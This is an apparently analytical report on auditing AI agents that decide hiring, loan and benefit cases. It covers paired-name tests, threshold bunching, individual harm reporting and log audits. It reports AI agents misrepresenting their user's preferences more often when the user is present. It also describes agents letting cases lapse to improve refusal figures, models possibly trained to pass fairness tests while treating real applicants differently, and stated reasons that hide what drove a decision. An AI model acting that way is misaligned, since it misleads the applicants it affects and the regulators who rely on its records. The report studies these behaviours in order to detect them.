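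A user's agent can also misstate what its user wants. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) found that agents in negotiation games presented a flexible preference as a fixed demand in 17 percent of runs when the user took part and 3 percent when the user did not. If a candidate's agent lost a job offer this way, the employer's records would show only that the candidate had turned it down.

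Deployers should record whether a user's agent took part, and which one, though an agent that hides its user's identity may also hide its own. A better check is to submit the same applicant through several agents and compare the results. Employers can also use such tests to choose a screener. When the models scored letters together with CVs, the choice of writing model affected DeepSeek V3.2's rankings more than twice as much as Gemini 3.5 Flash's. With letters alone, Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most affected of the nine models, so employers should test a screener on the material it will receive.

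### Better figures without better treatment

Suppose the regulator screens refusals, and a deployer with 1,000 cases a year from each group receives a warning after the first year:

| | White, year 1 | Minority, year 1 | White, year 2 | Minority, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 100 | 160 | 100 | 110 |
| Abandoned | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Approved | 850 | 790 | 850 | 790 |

The gap in refusals falls from six points to one, but the number of minority applicants approved does not rise, because the agent has let 50 cases lapse that it would previously have refused. An analyst can detect this by checking whether another bad outcome becomes more common as refusals fall.

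Bunching just above a threshold is another warning sign. If 40 deployers report approval ratios between 0.80 and 0.82, and only five report ratios between 0.78 and 0.80, some have probably adjusted their decisions or their records to pass the four-fifths rule. This is not always dishonest, because a deployer may have made real improvements and stopped as soon as it passed.

A developer could also train a model to treat testers' invented applicants equally without changing how it treats real ones. Morla and colleagues therefore keep some of their test profiles private, and publish a hash of each one so that outsiders can later confirm that nobody has replaced it. Keeping the profiles private makes it harder to memorise the right answers, but they acknowledge that it does not prevent every form of gaming. Random examinations would also help, as would varying the outcomes the regulator screens.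 Deployers will still be able to worsen some things that nobody measures, such as the help customers get after approval.

### Harm that creates no gap

Comparing groups won't reveal a fault that harms them all equally. If a faulty document reader raises refusals from 10 to 30 percent in both groups, the gap between them stays at zero. The regulator should track the level of each outcome as well as the gap, and compare it across versions of the agent and with similar deployers. A sudden rise may have another cause, such as a recession. If every deployer uses the same faulty reader, comparing deployers won't reveal the fault, but test files with known correct answers will.

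Harm to a group is harder to find when the records don't identify its members. Suppose people who write imperfect English make up 5 percent of applicants, and an agent refuses 40 percent of them instead of 10 percent. The overall refusal rate rises by only 1.5 percentage points, and the records don't show that the extra refusals all came from this group.

Arcuschin and colleagues found effects of this kind when they tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. Two of Google's Gemma models approved the same loan applicants 3.5 and 4.8 percentage points more often when they appeared proficient in English. A formal tone raised approval rates by 3.3 and 4.4 points. The researchers had a language model read 30 sample applications and suggest features that might matter, then tested each feature by adding it to and removing it from many applications. This method can uncover groups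 that no regulator had thought to record, but it will miss any feature that the language model does not suggest. Some of the features it finds may be legitimate grounds for a decision, such as language skills for a job that requires them.

### Evidence that arrives after the harm

Suppose an agent decides 500 cases a week from each group and develops an eight-point gap in approval rates on 1 January. It refuses about 40 more minority applicants a week than it should. If deployers file yearly by the following 1 March, as most mortgage lenders do, the agent will have wrongly refused about 2,400 people before the regulator receives a record. With quarterly reports due a month after each quarter, the number would be about 700.

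The deployer can act sooner if it tests its own results every week. An ordinary 5 percent test, repeated weekly as the data build up, has nearly a one-in-three chance of raising a false alarm within a year, so the deployer should use a stricter threshold. Requiring a z-score of 3 keeps that chance below 7 percent and would probably still catch this gap in the first week. The deployer should also decide in advance what to do after an alarm, such as restoring the previous version or passing cases to staff.

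*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that occasional checks do not equip regulators to oversee agents or intervene in what they do. It also criticises the EU's AI Act for assuming that a system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment. In June 2026 EU governments gave final approval to delaying the Act's main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

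Faster reporting cannot speed up results that take years to appear, such as mortgage defaults.

### Send matched applicants through the system

In a paired test, the tester submits two applications that are identical except for a signal of group membership, usually the name. Any consistent difference in the answers must come from that signal, so the test avoids omitted-variable bias, the main weakness of outcome data. Only pairs with different answers affect the result. In Gao and colleagues' test of GPT-3.5-turbo, 953 of 24,024 pairs favoured the White name and 443 favoured the Black name:

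Gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

z-score = (953 − 443) / √(953 + 443) = about 14

Of the 13 newer models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3 points, and none significantly favoured White names. The law forbids racial discrimination in either direction, so a screen for agents should test for both. That raises the z-score threshold for a 5 percent test from 1.64 to 1.96.

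AgentFairBench, the test by Morla and colleagues described earlier, has 24 invented profiles for hiring and 12 each for lending and medical triage. Each profile appears under six names, which suggest White, Black and Hispanic men and women. The researchers ran Anthropic's Haiku model and Llama 3.1 8B in all three areas, and report results for Anthropic's Sonnet and Fable models in hiring only. In four conditions, a model decided at once, reasoned first, imagined a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, or could ask for more information. A fifth made the prompt longer without asking for reasoning, to check whether length alone mattered.

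Each of the 7,909 decisions included a yes-or-no answer and a score. The researchers measured how often a new name changed the answer, how far apart the six scores were, and whether rates of success and requests for information differed between groups.

Their first draft contained a mistake that other testers could easily repeat. It compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six scores with the gap between two runs on the same input. The first gap was about 2.4 times as large, which they took as evidence of substantial bias. But the highest and lowest of six random scores are on average about 2.25 times as far apart as two random scores, so almost all of the apparent bias came from comparing six numbers with two.

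The corrected analysis shuffles the group labels within each profile and checks how often the shuffled averages differ as much as the real ones. After correction for multiple tests, four of the 34 combinations of model, area and condition showed a reliable difference, all in hiring. In all four, profiles with names suggesting White men had the lowest average score, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. In one, Sonnet advanced 50 percent of these profiles and 65 percent of those with names suggesting Black women, which fails the four-fifths rule.

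The gaps in requests for extra information, described earlier for hiring, were far from significant (p = 0.78). An earlier version of the paper reported a p-value of 0.063, just short of significance, because a programming error had discarded repeated answers. The researchers still describe the question as "unresolved rather than null", partly because Llama requested information so much more often than Haiku that the behaviour needs measuring.

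They also say that a passing result "must not be cited as deployment clearance". The hiring test had only a 66 percent chance of detecting an effect half as large as the random variation between repeated answers. Names can signal social class as well as race. Each decision was a single response from a model with no working tools, but a deployed agent might search the web or write to an employer. A regulator should therefore run paired tests on a copy of the deployer's whole system, with its real instructions. Some pairs should differ only in an irrelevant detail, because Seshadri and colleagues found that models which rank résumés could react about as strongly to such changes as to signals of race or gender.

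### Ask the people affected

In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose a way for people to report bad experiences with a particular AI system. An administrator analyses the reports together as they arrive and acts on certain patterns. This can reveal problems that nobody thought to record or test for.

Dai and colleagues' main precedent is the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System. After COVID-19 vaccination began, doctors described individual cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Researchers later analysed the system's reports together and found that the extra risk appeared to be limited to younger men. By contrast, the CFPB passes each complaint to the company involved for a reply. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from patterns in those complaints, although academics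 have found worrying patterns.

Public complaints can also bring quick action. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o about a week after users began posting examples of its excessive flattery. But that fault affected users of all kinds, and the examples were entertaining to read. A fault that delays benefit claims for a few hundred people would attract much less attention.

The main statistical problem is the unknown denominator. A hundred reports about an agent may mean that it is bad or that many people use it. In earlier work, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, compare a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who dealt with the system. Suppose minority applicants are 20 percent of a deployer's applicants but file 35 percent of the reports, which is 1.75 times their share. If they file at most 1.25 times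 as many reports per harm as the average applicant, then:

Minority risk ≥ 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average

Because that average includes the minority applicants, their risk is at least 1.56 times everyone else's. But if they might file twice as many reports per harm, the lower limit on their risk falls to 0.875 times the average, so the reports do not show a higher risk.

Decision records can supply the 20 percent if they include people who left before a formal decision. The 1.25 can't be calculated from the reports, but a regulator could estimate it by asking a random sample of applicants whether they had suffered the harm and whether they had reported it. When the researchers tried their method on mortgage decisions and vaccine reports, it identified groups already known to fare worse, using only a fraction of the original data.

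A lack of reports does not show that an agent is safe, since people may not notice their losses, as in Project Deal. Organised campaigns can also flood the system with false reports, so an unusual pattern should lead to an investigation before any penalty.

### Check the logs, but test the reasons

Logs are good evidence of what an agent did, but less reliable evidence of why. The synthetic loan-servicing audit found its planted bias because the agent had written down its guess about each customer's sex, which a real agent may not do. In 2025 experiments by Yanda Chen and others, reasoning models that relied on a hint mentioned doing so less than 20 percent of the time, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). *Lie to Me* (2026) adds that a model can appear to report its reasoning faithfully and still be hard to monitor if it leaves out key factors.

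Arcuschin and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 pairs of loan applications that differed only in one sentence about religion. In one pair, the model's stated reason for rejecting one application was that the applicant's debts were too high, and its stated reason for approving the other was that good credit outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When changing the sentence about religion reversed a decision, the model's stated reasons included religion only 12 percent of the time.

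An auditor who searches the logs only for explicit mentions of race can also penalise the model whose answers disclose more. One race-related feature was mentioned in 67.5 percent of Grok 4.1 Fast's answers and 6 percent of GPT-4.1's, yet race affected GPT-4.1's decisions too.

A better check, described in *Position* (2026), is to change the factor that the agent called decisive and see whether the decision changes. Suppose an agent says it refused 50 applicants because it could not verify their employment. The auditor adds proof of employment to each file and runs the cases again. If the agent now approves 45, the stated reason was probably important. If it still refuses 40, something else mattered more in most cases. The auditor can then change facts that the agent did not mention, such as the applicant's name.

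This second kind of test can work well. Arcuschin and colleagues told a model to apply biases without mentioning them, and their method detected 34 of the 40 they had planted. To test a deployed agent, the auditor needs the model version and instructions from the time of the decision, and should run each case several times. Even then, a rerun can't reproduce everything that happened, such as how quickly an employer replied.

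### Choose a method for each failure

| Failure | Method that can detect it | What the method needs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent changes during the year | Outcome records split by version, and the same paired tests every week | Dates of all declared changes |
| Open-ended tasks leave no comparable cases | Paired tests | A fair way to grade the answers |
| Deployers share a model and its errors | Records pooled by version and grouped by instructions | Common codes for agents, and a way to link one person's applications |
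| The applicant's agent is weaker | Paired tests that change only the applicant's agent | Access to the deployer's screening system |
| The deployer tunes its results to the reported measure | Secret paired tests, and log audits of abandoned cases | Test cases that the deployer has not seen |
| Everyone is treated badly | Outcome levels over time, and test files with known answers | A reliable standard for correct decisions |
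| The harmed group is not in the records | Individual reports, followed by paired tests | People who notice the harm and report it |
| Reports arrive after the harm | Weekly tests by the deployer, and individual reports | A threshold suited to repeated testing, and a plan for stopping the agent |
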